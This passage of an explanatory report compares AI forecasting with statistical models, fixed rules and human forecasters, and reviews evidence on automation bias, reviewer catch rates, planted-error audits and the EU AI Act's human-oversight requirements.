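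The institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The systems did not seem to fully understand what a condition was. The researchers expected gradual improvement and thought the systems still trailed top superforecasters. The researchers were working on a new test, with results due in a few months.

Even a perfect conditional forecast can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose a company places 50 orders during shortages and 50 at normal times. It is more likely to try a new supplier when goods are scarce, and does so for 40 of the shortage orders and 10 of the others.

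| | Old supplier | New supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage | 5 of 10 late (50%) | 16 of 40 late (40%) |
| Normal times | 8 of 40 late (20%) | 1 of 10 late (10%) |
| All orders | 13 of 50 late (26%) | 17 of 50 late (34%) |

The new supplier is ten percentage points less likely to deliver late than the old one, both in shortages and at normal times. But the company mostly uses it during shortages, when any supplier is more likely to be late. If the company asks how likely an order from each supplier is to be late, the correct answers are therefore 34% for the new one and 26% for the old one. A manager who acted on these figures would wrongly keep the old supplier.

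The manager needs a causal forecast, which compares what would happen to the same order with each supplier. Prediction markets have trouble with such questions because nobody can observe both outcomes, so nobody knows which bets to pay. Alexander describes how AI systems might solve this by adding more conditions. If the company asks separately about shortages and normal times, the conditional forecasts give the right answer. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a team of people to forecast but manageable for a machine.

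At least one company already does something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method would still fail if the developers left out a circumstance that affects both the decision and the result. The institute plans to test causal forecasts with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and replay from there many times to see what difference it makes. The test will be useful if AI systems do worse on causal questions than on ordinary ones by about the same amount in the game as in real life.

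### Distant and unfamiliar events

The Metaculus Cup covers about four months. ForecastBench includes some questions about events up to ten years away, but most of its questions settled so far had short horizons. An employee of the forecasting company Mantic told the Hindustan Times that people still had an edge over AI when forecasting years ahead, but competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough to test this.

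Agreement between forecasters is a poor substitute for a track record. When Alexander asked whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040, FutureSearch gave a 7% chance, Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how she read the question. All three may have relied on the same history of failed vaccines, and if that history turns out to be a bad guide, they will all be wrong.

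Good forecasters have done badly at predicting progress in AI. Alexander says that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it then solved one. Events with a 5% chance do happen, and some experts regard all the underestimates as a single error about how fast AI would improve. Others think the usual method of starting from historical base rates and adjusting slightly doesn't suit this field.

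The researchers told Alexander that asking a model to assume fast progress doesn't help, because the model just raises all its AI-related estimates without working out the consequences. FutureSearch gave a particular kind of US–China treaty to slow down AI a 1% chance, and Preseen gave it 2.2%. Alexander, who supports efforts to bring about such a treaty, rejected these forecasts because he decided the question was probably outside what the systems are good at. He admitted that it looked bad to dismiss them the first time they contradicted his views. Without a record on similar questions, there is little reason either to trust the forecasts or to dismiss them.

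### Questions nobody has made precise

Forecasters in a contest answer questions that somebody else has written. An organisation usually starts with a vague worry, such as whether a new government will be bad for business, and has to turn it into a question that a forecaster can answer. Good Judgment reported in April 2026 that leading models were poor at this. In its trials, the models wrote questions that relied on nonexistent data, left it unclear what would count as a "yes", and missed the political context that made a question worth asking.

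Toby Shevlane, a cofounder of Mantic, was more favourable in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, published in October. He said the most advanced models could now formulate their own questions about the future and assign probabilities to the possible outcomes. The models may have improved in the meantime, but both companies have something to sell, and neither supports its claim with a published test.

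De Neufville thinks using forecasts may now be harder than making them accurate. The probability of one outcome is of limited use to someone who also needs to know why it is likely, what would change it and how the alternatives compare. A team of people takes too long and costs too much to answer every follow-up question, whereas an AI system can answer dozens in an afternoon. But many of those questions will be conditional or causal, and the contests have not tested AI systems on those kinds.

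## Language models against statistical models and fixed rules

For many decisions, the alternative to a language model is a spreadsheet, a statistical formula or a rule such as "refuse any refund claimed after 30 days". A fixed rule gives identical claims the same result. Anyone can read it and predict where it will go wrong, for example with a customer who was in hospital on the 30th day and claimed on the 31st. A language model might treat that customer better, but nobody could list in advance the cases it would get wrong.

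These advantages do not make a fixed rule accurate. If most late claims are genuine, the rule will be wrong about most of them. Some deterministic tools that organisations use every day also contain many errors.

### Errors in working spreadsheets

Raymond Panko, who studies business computing at the University of Hawaii, has collected audits of spreadsheets that organisations were using. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) gives Panko's totals from 2005. Auditors found at least one error in 94% of 88 spreadsheets, and in the 43 with a reported cell error rate, an average of 5.2% of cells were wrong. Panko's *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) reports lower rates, of 1.1%, 2.2% and 2.5%, from audits that counted only original mistakes and not the cells made wrong by them. The method of counting matters because in another audit, of 50 spreadsheets, each mistake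 affected about ten cells on average.

Even when only 1.1% of formulas contain errors, a large spreadsheet is unlikely to be free of them. For a spreadsheet with 100 different formulas, *Correctness is not enough* (2008) gives a 67% chance of at least one error at that rate and a 92% chance at 2.5%. The calculation for agents that work in many steps uses the same arithmetic.

Most of these errors probably do little harm. According to *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), only about 5% of spreadsheets contain a "show stopper", and many other errors are too small to change a decision. The 5% figure is rough because it comes from interviews with two professional auditors, as *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) explains. The samples may also be unrepresentative, because auditors may have picked spreadsheets they suspected, or important ones that people had already checked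 carefully.

The computer does the sums correctly in all these cases, and the errors come from the people who write the formulas. *Sarbanes-Oxley* adds that working more carefully reduces their error rate only modestly. A spreadsheet with correct formulas can also give a wrong total if, say, somebody forgot to update the exchange rate.

An error rate per cell can't be compared with a language model's error rate per answer, so these audits don't show which tool is more accurate. But somebody who rejects a language model because it sometimes errs, and goes back to an unaudited spreadsheet, is still relying on a tool that may contain errors.

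### Why weather services stopped relying on a single run

A weather model starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state and uses equations from physics to calculate what happens next. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a simple simulation from a printout that gave one value as 0.506 instead of 0.506127. Although both runs followed the same equations exactly, the new one soon drifted away from the old one, until they no longer resembled each other.

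Real measurements of the atmosphere are much less precise than Lorenz's printout. If a temperature is wrong by 0.1 degrees at the start and the error doubles every two days, it will be wrong by 3.2 degrees after ten days. Running the model again from the same starting data will give the same forecast, so it won't reveal the error.

Since 1992 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run its model many times from slightly different starting conditions. It later added small random changes to the calculations. If nearly all the runs produce a storm, forecasters can be fairly confident of one. If the runs disagree, the outlook is uncertain. The Centre replaced a single repeatable answer with a probability, which Palmer and Richardson found more useful at every cost-loss ratio.

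Meteorologists check that the spread of their forecast runs matches the size of the errors. A user who asks a language model the same question 50 times would have to check the answers in the same way before treating their spread as a measure of uncertainty.

### Forecasts from numbers alone

Businesses often need to predict the next values of a time series, a set of numbers recorded at regular intervals, such as daily sales. *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) describes the two classical families of formula for this. ARIMA predicts the next value from earlier values and its own recent errors, and it works with the changes between values to remove any trend. Exponential smoothing averages past values, giving less and less weight to older ones. Both have only a few settings, which a computer fits to each series.

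A newer alternative is the time-series foundation model, a neural network trained on a huge number of time series instead of text. It often has the same general design as a language model. It can forecast a series it has never seen without first being fitted to it. Meyer and colleagues, who develop such models, report that on public benchmarks the best of them now beat methods tuned to the particular task.

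In 2024 many researchers were adapting language models to forecast time series. In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) tested three popular systems built on GPT-2 or LLaMA, two early language models, against three altered versions of each. One version removed the language model, and the other two replaced it with a small component that had never been trained on text. The researchers compared the versions on 13 datasets using two measures of error, for a total of 26 comparisons per system. At least one altered version had lower error than the original in all 26 comparisons for one system, 22 for another and 19 for the third.

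If all four versions of a system were equally good, one of the three altered versions would still come first about 75% of the time, or in 19 or 20 comparisons out of 26. The result for the system with 19 therefore suggests that the language model didn't help, but not that it did harm. It did add computing time, since the simpler versions trained and ran up to about 1,000 times faster.

Those systems used language models as parts, but *STRIDE* (Ahamed, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) included general-purpose models that simply read the numbers and wrote a forecast. The table shows their average errors on ten datasets, relative to a naive forecast that repeats an earlier value. Lower is better, and a score of 1 is roughly as good as the naive forecast. The paper's own system, also called STRIDE, combines a small language model with the forecasting model Chronos-2. Five of the datasets resemble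 its training data.

| Forecaster | Type | Five datasets like STRIDE's training data | Five other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | Classical formula | 0.94 | 1.79 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Time-series model | 1.34 | 0.84 |
| Chronos-2 | Time-series model | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Language model | 1.46 | 1.20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Language model | 0.85 | 1.41 |
| STRIDE | Combined | 0.62 | 0.72 |

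Chronos-2 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the language models, on nine of the ten datasets. Gemini and ARIMA were much closer. Gemini had the better average, but ARIMA had the smaller error on six datasets. Very poor results on road traffic and New York taxi rides worsened ARIMA's average. Both follow strong daily and weekly cycles that the basic ARIMA formula doesn't include, which may explain the poor results.

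The ranking also depends on the measure of error. On one set of data-centre records, TimesFM-2.5 did more than four times worse than ARIMA by the relative measure, but its plain average error was lower. An organisation should therefore choose a measure that reflects the consequences of its own errors.

Language models are improving at this task. Gemini 2.5 Pro's error averaged 1.56 over the ten datasets, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 1.13. Google has since released stronger models, which may have narrowed the gap further. But *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, August 2026), a survey, concludes that current evidence does not establish that language models extend numerical series more accurately than specialised models. A company with years of sales figures and no other information should use a forecasting program, which also costs far less to run.

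Forecasting programs have weaknesses too. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) cites a study of six public datasets in which the stated uncertainty of five time-series models became less reliable the further ahead they forecast.

### When the numbers leave something out

Unlike a formula based only on past sales, a language model can use a notice that a shop will close for repairs next week to forecast the shop's sales. *Context is Key* (2024) tested this ability with forecasting tasks that each included text essential to a good forecast. A simple way of prompting a language model beat all the other methods tested, including statistical and time-series models, although the language models also showed some critical shortcomings. Because the paper included only tasks that required the text, the result doesn't show how often text is essential in practice.

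Someone can also turn the news into numbers. Many forecasting programs can use a column of data that marks the days when the shop will be closed, for example. Meyer and colleagues found that giving their model this kind of information about the future, such as planned promotions, raised its skill score by 6.3 percentage points across 30 tasks. Regular events such as public holidays are easy to record this way, but nobody can prepare a column for every kind of news that might matter.

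### Football forecasts

The 2026 World Cup let researchers compare language models with statistical systems and simple rules on events that depend on both numbers and news. In Forecast 2026, a project at Trinity College Dublin, football fans, AI agents and conventional statistical systems gave probabilities for a win, a loss or a draw in each match, and gained or lost points relative to the betting odds. On 2 July, with the tournament still under way, The Scientist (2026) reported average scores of −158 for the AI agents and −725 for the fans, and a score of −2,322 for traditional betting models. The gap between agents and fans was smaller among those who had forecast more than half of the matches.

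This is weak evidence against statistical systems, even though they appear to have done far worse than the language models. The article compares the statistical systems' score only with the frequent forecasters' scores, which it does not give. If points add up from match to match, a system that forecast every match had many more chances to lose points than a fan who forecast three. The project also did not appear to have published final results by early December.

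Simple rules did well in other tests. In the hobby project *How the five AIs actually did* (2026), a blogger compared five language models with about 20 lines of code that looked up the teams in a ranking table. Over the 72 group matches, the code picked the right result 45 times. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, got 47 right, and GPT-5.5 got 40. The models' advantage was mainly in guessing exact scores.

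In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) gave four leading models web access and up to $100 of pretend money to bet on each of the 104 matches. None had a better Brier score than the betting market, though the closest was only 0.002 behind. The models' probabilities followed the market's almost exactly, so they contained little independent information. Betting $100 on the bookmakers' favourite every time would have made a profit of $1,041, or 10% of the money staked. Grok, the most successful model, made $650, also about 10% of its stakes, and Claude Opus 4.8 lost $275. In this tournament, favourites won more often than the odds implied, so the rule's profit was partly luck.

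Only one of these studies separated the value of news from that of statistics. In *Information Specialization and Constrained Synthesis in Multi-Agent LLM Forecasting*, Varghese, Bickmann and Sandmann (2026) told one copy of Gemini 3.1 Pro to rely on performance statistics and another on news about injuries, tactics and press conferences. Each copy predicted the three most likely scores for each of the last 56 matches. The copy using news included the actual score in 23 matches, and the copy using statistics did so in 20. The betting market also got 23, and a fixed list of the most common football scores got 14.

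A difference of three matches could easily be luck. When only the most likely score counted, both copies got seven right and the market got 11. The fixed list, which did not depend on who was playing, got eight. A forecaster can use much more information than a simple rule and still do no better on a question where chance matters so much.

Statistical models can also take in news indirectly, through betting odds. Observer's *The World Cup Is Proving the Business Value of A.I. Prediction Models* (2026) describes the model run by the sports data company Opta, which combines these odds with ratings based on past results. The odds already reflect injuries and team selection, because the people who bet have read the news. Spain won 16.1% of Opta's simulations of the tournament. The simulations involve chance, but Opta ran 25,000 of them, so a repeat would rarely change Spain's figure by more than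 half a percentage point.

### Rare events

Rare events are hard to predict with any method, because most alarms tend to be false and there are few past cases for fitting a formula. Chen (2025), in *AgentCaster*, tested 12 versions of language models on tornado forecasts for the United States over 40 days in spring 2025. Each day a model could request any of 3,625 maps from a conventional weather program, along with detailed readings for particular places. It then marked areas on a map with the chance of a tornado nearby.

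Chen compared these maps with the official outlooks of human forecasters at the US Storm Prediction Center. The score measured how well the marked areas overlapped with areas calculated from actual tornado reports. The human forecasters scored 18.3% and the best model, a version of GPT-5, scored 8.5%. The human forecasters marked some risk on 11 of the 22 days when almost no tornado risk existed anywhere, and OpenAI's o3 marked some on all 22.

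The score gives more weight to dangerous days, and three major outbreaks account for about 44% of the total weight. The best model almost matched the human forecasters on one of them, so the forecasters' overall lead depends heavily on the other two days. The models are also more than a year old, and current ones may do much better. The test is better evidence about where errors arise. The models had output from a good weather program, and much of their error came from misreading it.

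### Dividing the work

Forecasting programs are better with long numerical series and language models can use text, so it makes sense to combine them. One common design lets a language model call a calculator or a forecasting program. For example, when a purchasing manager asks how many pumps the company will need in March, the model finds the sales history, runs the program and reports the answer. The arithmetic will be right, but the model may pick the wrong product, leave out a month of sales or misreport the result, and the program's forecast may be wrong. If the system records what the model sent to the program, an auditor can rerun that step and see which of these happened.

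In high-stakes decisions, it is safer to have fixed code make the decision and a language model only describe it. Suppose a bank's program refuses any loan whose repayments would exceed 40% of the applicant's income, and a model writes the letter. A badly written letter cannot change who gets a loan. The decision can still be wrong if the 40% limit is a poor guide to who will repay or if the income figure is inaccurate. And if the letter gives a false reason, the applicant may waste an appeal on the wrong point. The bank can reduce this risk by having the program insert the reason and the figures.

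Alternatively, a language model can extract facts from documents and pass them to a formula. Dawes recommended the same division of work between experts and formulas. The formula combines the facts the same way every time, and a person can check each extracted fact against the document. But the formula will also use any wrong facts it is given. If it needs ten facts and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, independently, about 10% of cases will contain at least one error. Some of these errors will make no difference, but a missing minus sign could reverse the result.

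STRIDE combines the two more closely. A small language model writes an analysis of the trends and cycles in the series, and its internal state as it writes becomes an extra input to Chronos-2. Compared with Chronos-2 alone, this reduced the average error by 20% on data like the training data and by 7% on other data. The 7% is the better guide for a company whose data is new to the system. Unlike in the bank's design, nobody can inspect what passes between the two parts, because it consists of numbers with no plain meaning. The written analysis may not reflect what changed the forecast.

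Adding another language model does not always help. Varghese and colleagues had one copy of Gemini criticise the two sets of football forecasts and another combine them. The combined forecasts included the right score in 18 matches, fewer than either original set. The original sets shared at least two of their three scores in 50 of the 56 matches, so there was little to combine.

### Programs that check the answer

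A fixed program can make an error-prone model dependable if it can recognise a correct answer. Suppose a school needs a timetable in which no teacher or room has two classes at once. Such a timetable is hard to find, but a short program can quickly check a proposed one. If a model produces a valid timetable in only 10% of independent attempts, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one of 50 attempts will be valid. The program rejects the invalid ones, so the school never has to use them. If the model makes the same mistake in every attempt, the program rejects them all and the school gets no timetable.

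This works much less well if the checker makes mistakes. Suppose it wrongly accepts 1% of invalid answers. If 10% of the model's attempts are valid, about 8% of the accepted answers will be invalid. If only 1% are valid, about half of the accepted answers will be invalid. Medical tests for rare diseases produce many false positives for the same reason.

The strictest checkers are proof checkers, programs that accept a mathematical proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so it doesn't matter how unreliable the proof's author is. In October 2026 Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, after fixing bugs in some of them. Such work used to be very slow, and people needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of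 an operating system.

A proof covers only the stated property. For example, some of Anthropic's proofs show that certain test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. They don't show that the library calculates the right answer, or that it is safe with larger inputs or in programs that do several things at once. The stated property can still be the wrong one, so a person has to judge whether it is the one that matters. Ordinary software tests are easier to write but weaker, because they show only that the program worked on the cases somebody tried.

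Most decisions have no such checker. No program can confirm today that a supplier will deliver on time next month or that a job applicant will do well. Programs can still check parts of the work, such as whether the amounts on an invoice add up to its total or whether a cited court case exists. Passing such a check may be little evidence that the rest is right. In Chen's tornado test, software rejected forecasts in the wrong file format, and one version of Gemini produced a valid file on only 16 of the 40 days. But the format check could not detect whether the risk was in the right place, and even the best model's valid forecasts were off by an average of 358 kilometres.

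## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

When no program can check a model's answer, the usual remedy is to have a person approve it before anyone acts on it. This works only if the reviewer catches a good share of the errors without overriding too many correct answers. The earlier cost examples assumed a reviewer who caught half of the errors and wrongly overrode 1% of the correct answers, but many people in the experiments did worse.

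### Two forms of automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning. It leads to errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

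In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some people in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect, and gave others only the instruments. When the aid failed to point out an event, the people who had it were more likely to miss the event than the people without it. People with the aid also followed its advice when fully reliable instruments showed that the advice was wrong.

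The review's clearest evidence of the first form comes from a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. They were shown suggested ratings, which they believed came from a new AI product but which the researchers had written. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
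|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. People would probably not trust a real product this much for long if it erred 30% of the time, so these figures don't predict what happens in a clinic. According to the review, the fluent prose of language models could make automation bias worse, but it found no study that had tested this directly.

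Errors of omission are harder for a reviewer to avoid because the system often decides what the reviewer sees. In the recruitment system that Punzi and colleagues examined, the AI scores all the applicants and produces a shortlist, from which a recruiter makes the final choice. The recruiter can reject an unsuitable person on the shortlist but cannot choose a good applicant whom the system left off.

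### A diagnostic aid that got steadily worse

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors would notice an AI system breaking down. They asked 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal, and told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. The AI's recommendations were right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. For those last ten, the picture of each sound also came from a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong.

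The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block of ten recordings to 58% in the last. Half of them had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's recommendation, a technique called cognitive forcing. The accuracy of these initial classifications did not fall significantly, so harder recordings don't explain the decline. Deciding first did not prevent the decline. In the last block, this group's final answers were right 52% of the time, close to chance, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first.

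The group that decided first also became less confident in its unaided answers, although these were as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly about changes.

The results also give rough figures for catch rates and false overrides. In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so the participants' accuracy, 58%, was also their catch rate. In the first block, the AI got one answer in ten wrong and the participants got almost two in ten wrong. They must therefore have replaced nearly 10% of the AI's correct answers with wrong ones if they never caught its errors, and about 21% if they always did.

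Human review therefore made the results worse while the system worked well. Once the system began to fail, review corrected some errors, but the participants would have done better without the AI. The system failed faster and more completely than it would in most real malfunctions, and the participants had no patient to examine and no medical records. A doctor with that information might catch more errors, though a subtler fault would be harder to notice.

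### How AI help changes people's own judgment

Reviewers are most useful when they get right what the model gets wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, using 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a factual claim was true. They recruited 416 people online and took the most common answer from groups of three. Some groups had no AI help. Others saw up to three possible answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, in random order, each with a short rationale.

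Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 62.5% without help and 61.7% with it. But on the questions that Sonnet had got wrong when tested separately, the groups' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. On the questions it had got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points. For every 1,000 questions, that works out as follows:

| | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet wrong, people right | 127 | 71 |
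| Sonnet right, people wrong | 155 | 107 |
| People right in total | 625 | 617 |

An organisation relying on these people to correct Sonnet would have lost 56 of its 127 possible corrections, though anyone looking only at the totals would conclude that the help made little difference. A second kind of help had a similar effect. Google's Gemini split each question into smaller ones and filled in most of the answers, which raised overall accuracy to 64.5% but lowered accuracy on Gemini's own errors from 36.2% to 21.8%.

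Shi and colleagues describe these as observational comparisons, so the help may not have caused the whole difference. The suggestions people saw may also have differed from Sonnet's answers in its separate test. Even without help, people correctly answered only about a third of the questions Sonnet got wrong, because many of those questions were hard for everybody. Reviewers who know the subject well might do much better.

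A reviewer who can't tell whether an answer is right should say so and pass the case on. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) found in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* that people rarely do this once an AI has offered an answer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let them decline to answer. They chose details that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

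In one experiment, people without AI answered "I don't know" to 44% of the questions, compared with 3% for those who could consult it. In another, access to the AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10% and more than doubled people's confidence. Showing the AI's answer automatically had much the same effect as letting people ask for it.

Paying ten cents for a right answer and deducting ten for a wrong one helped a little. When the researchers reminded people of the money before every question, those with AI access declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%, but those without it declined 41% of the time. These experiments suggest that a low referral rate among reviewers is poor evidence that the model's answers are good. They don't show how often AI advice does harm, since the questions were picked to make the AI fail and newer models got many of them right.

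### The same wrong grade from a colleague or a machine

Reviewers may also treat an error differently if they think a machine made it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise graded 5 out of 10. The exercise had five answers, each marked as correct or incorrect. Some teachers saw a version with four correct answers, for which the fair grade was 8, and others saw one with a single correct answer, for which it was 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI system.

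When the grade was too harsh, the teachers' own grades were off by an average of 1.4 points if the 5 supposedly came from a colleague and 1.6 if it supposedly came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the gap was 0.3 points, or 22%. The teachers left more of the AI's error in place, apparently because strictness made it seem more competent. When the grade was too generous, the label made no significant difference, so the teachers weren't simply deferring to AI.

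The label seems to have had a smaller effect than the suggested grade. Teachers could work out the fair grade just by counting the correct answers, but on average they left about half of a three-point error uncorrected, whoever had supposedly made it. They were answering a survey that affected no real student's grade, so they may have taken less care than usual.

People can also be too reluctant to accept good advice. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart scans, half of which showed a severely narrowed valve. Working alone, they misdiagnosed 20.6% of the severe cases. The AI flagged every severe case. When the cardiologists could see its results, they became faster and more consistent, but their misdiagnosis rate fell only slightly.

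### When people and AI do better together

The best evidence on when human involvement helps comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone.

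The result depended heavily on which was better. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the results 0.54 worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
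| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This is a problem for human review of the strongest models, because fewer people can improve on a model as it gets better. But review may still help. A doctor who diagnoses less accurately than a model may still know that it was given the wrong patient's chart, and a test that gives both the same information can't measure that.

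Most of these experiments gave people little chance to find out when the AI was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the analysis and found only ten in which participants were given the right answers as they worked. When people received both the AI's explanations and the right answers, the person and the AI together tended to outperform the better of the two working alone, by 0.3 standard deviations. With explanations but no right answers, the combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better one alone.

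The first of those figures is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the experiments compared feedback with no feedback directly, so something else about the studies might explain the difference. Still, explanations are plausibly more useful to someone who has learned which ones to distrust.

Human checkpoints can also work well when people decide whether a project should continue, instead of approving one answer after another. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) had AI agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 carry out social science research 200 times, using four large datasets. In half of the runs, the agents worked without human checks. In the other half, a person had to approve the research question, the method and the final publication. Expert reviewers found critical failures in 72% of the unchecked runs and 16% of the checked runs.

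The human checks account for only part of the improvement. The runs with human checks also used fixed code to prepare the data and calculate the results, while in the unchecked runs the model wrote its own. A further 80 runs suggested that the fixed code and the human checks each helped. The 16% figure is too low if it is meant to count every serious defect, since the experts thought 35% of the checked runs used methods that could not support the runs' causal claims. The figure may also leave out projects that a person had already stopped.

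*AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* is both the title and the main result of a 2026 paper by Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues. The paper compared these teams on a related task, checking whether published social science could be reproduced.

### Measuring the catch rate

Catch rates vary so much between tasks that an organisation has to measure its own. It can take outputs known to be correct, add realistic mistakes to some, mix them all into the ordinary work and count how many of the mistakes reviewers correct. Airports test their X-ray screeners this way, with software that adds the image of a weapon to the scan of a real bag.

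Suppose a reviewer corrects 60 of 100 planted errors. The catch rate is about 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 50% to 69%. If the reviewer also corrected 30 real errors in the same period, the model probably made about 50, and the reviewer missed about 20. Measuring the catch rate from real errors alone would take much longer. At an error rate of 1%, it would take about 10,000 cases to collect 100 errors, and somebody would have to find the ones the reviewer missed.

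If the planted errors are easier to spot than the model's real ones, the true catch rate will be lower than the estimate. The teachers' responses to harsh and generous grades suggest planting errors in both directions, such as payments that are too high and others that are too low. Planted errors may also make reviewers more alert than usual, which is a good reason to keep planting them. Someone must keep a list of the planted errors and remove each one before anybody acts on it.

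Planting errors also lets the organisation tell reviewers at once what they missed, because it already knows the right answer. Berger and colleagues' results suggest that such feedback may help people learn when to trust the model. In many jobs, reviewers would otherwise learn the real outcome too late or never.

The organisation should also count false overrides, where a reviewer changes a correct answer to a wrong one, because a reviewer who catches half of the model's errors can still introduce more errors than they remove. To find these, a second expert can check a sample of the changed cases without knowing which answer came from the model.

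### Giving reviewers a realistic job

A reviewer who has to approve 400 cases in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to open a court ruling and find the passage a model cited. Reviewing fewer cases properly may catch more errors. Suppose the 400 cases contain 20 errors and a hurried reviewer catches 20% of them, or four. If the office could pick out 100 cases that contained half of the errors, and the reviewer caught 60% of those ten errors, the total would be six.

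Reviewers should check cases where an error would be serious or the model seems unsure, but they should also check a random sample of the rest, because a model can be wrong even when it seems confident. If a random sample of 300 from 9,000 unreviewed cases contains three errors, the whole group probably contains about 90. The organisation can then decide whether to accept that many errors or review more cases.

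Reviewers also need evidence that doesn't come from the model, because a model's reasons for its answer may only make the answer more persuasive. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025) reports an experiment in which people screened proposals with AI advice. On subjective criteria, they followed the advice 12 percentage points more often when it came with a written rationale. Showing reviewers alternative answers doesn't reliably help either. In Shi and colleagues' tests on deception, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, people who picked one of the suggestions chose the right one only 11% of the time.

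Shi and colleagues cite more promising results from an earlier fact-checking study, in which people relied on AI more appropriately when it gave them search results and evidence without its own verdict. Someone reviewing an insurance claim could receive the policy, the photographs and the relevant clause, and decide before learning what the model recommended. Schlicker's trial shows that this arrangement is weak if the reviewer can change their answer after seeing the recommendation. A stronger version keeps the reviewer's first answer and sends any disagreement with the model to another person.

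Whether that is worthwhile depends on how good the third person is. In Shi and colleagues' data, people working alone and Sonnet were both right on about 50% of the questions, and exactly one of them was right on another 28%. The third person would have to choose the right answer in at least 55% of those cases to do better than Sonnet alone. That may be hard, since the automatic methods the researchers tried for choosing between people and models did slightly worse on average than the better of the two.

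Finally, somebody must be able to stop the system, and noticing that it needs stopping shouldn't be left to individual reviewers. Few participants in the heart-sound trial realised that the AI was failing, but they went against its recommendations more often as the trial went on, from at most 29% of the time in the first block to 58% in the last. A hospital that tracked disagreements across all its doctors could have seen this rise and switched the system off, even if no doctor had reported a problem. Schlicker and colleagues likewise argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy doctors to detect such failures.

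### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar. Another article requires the organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

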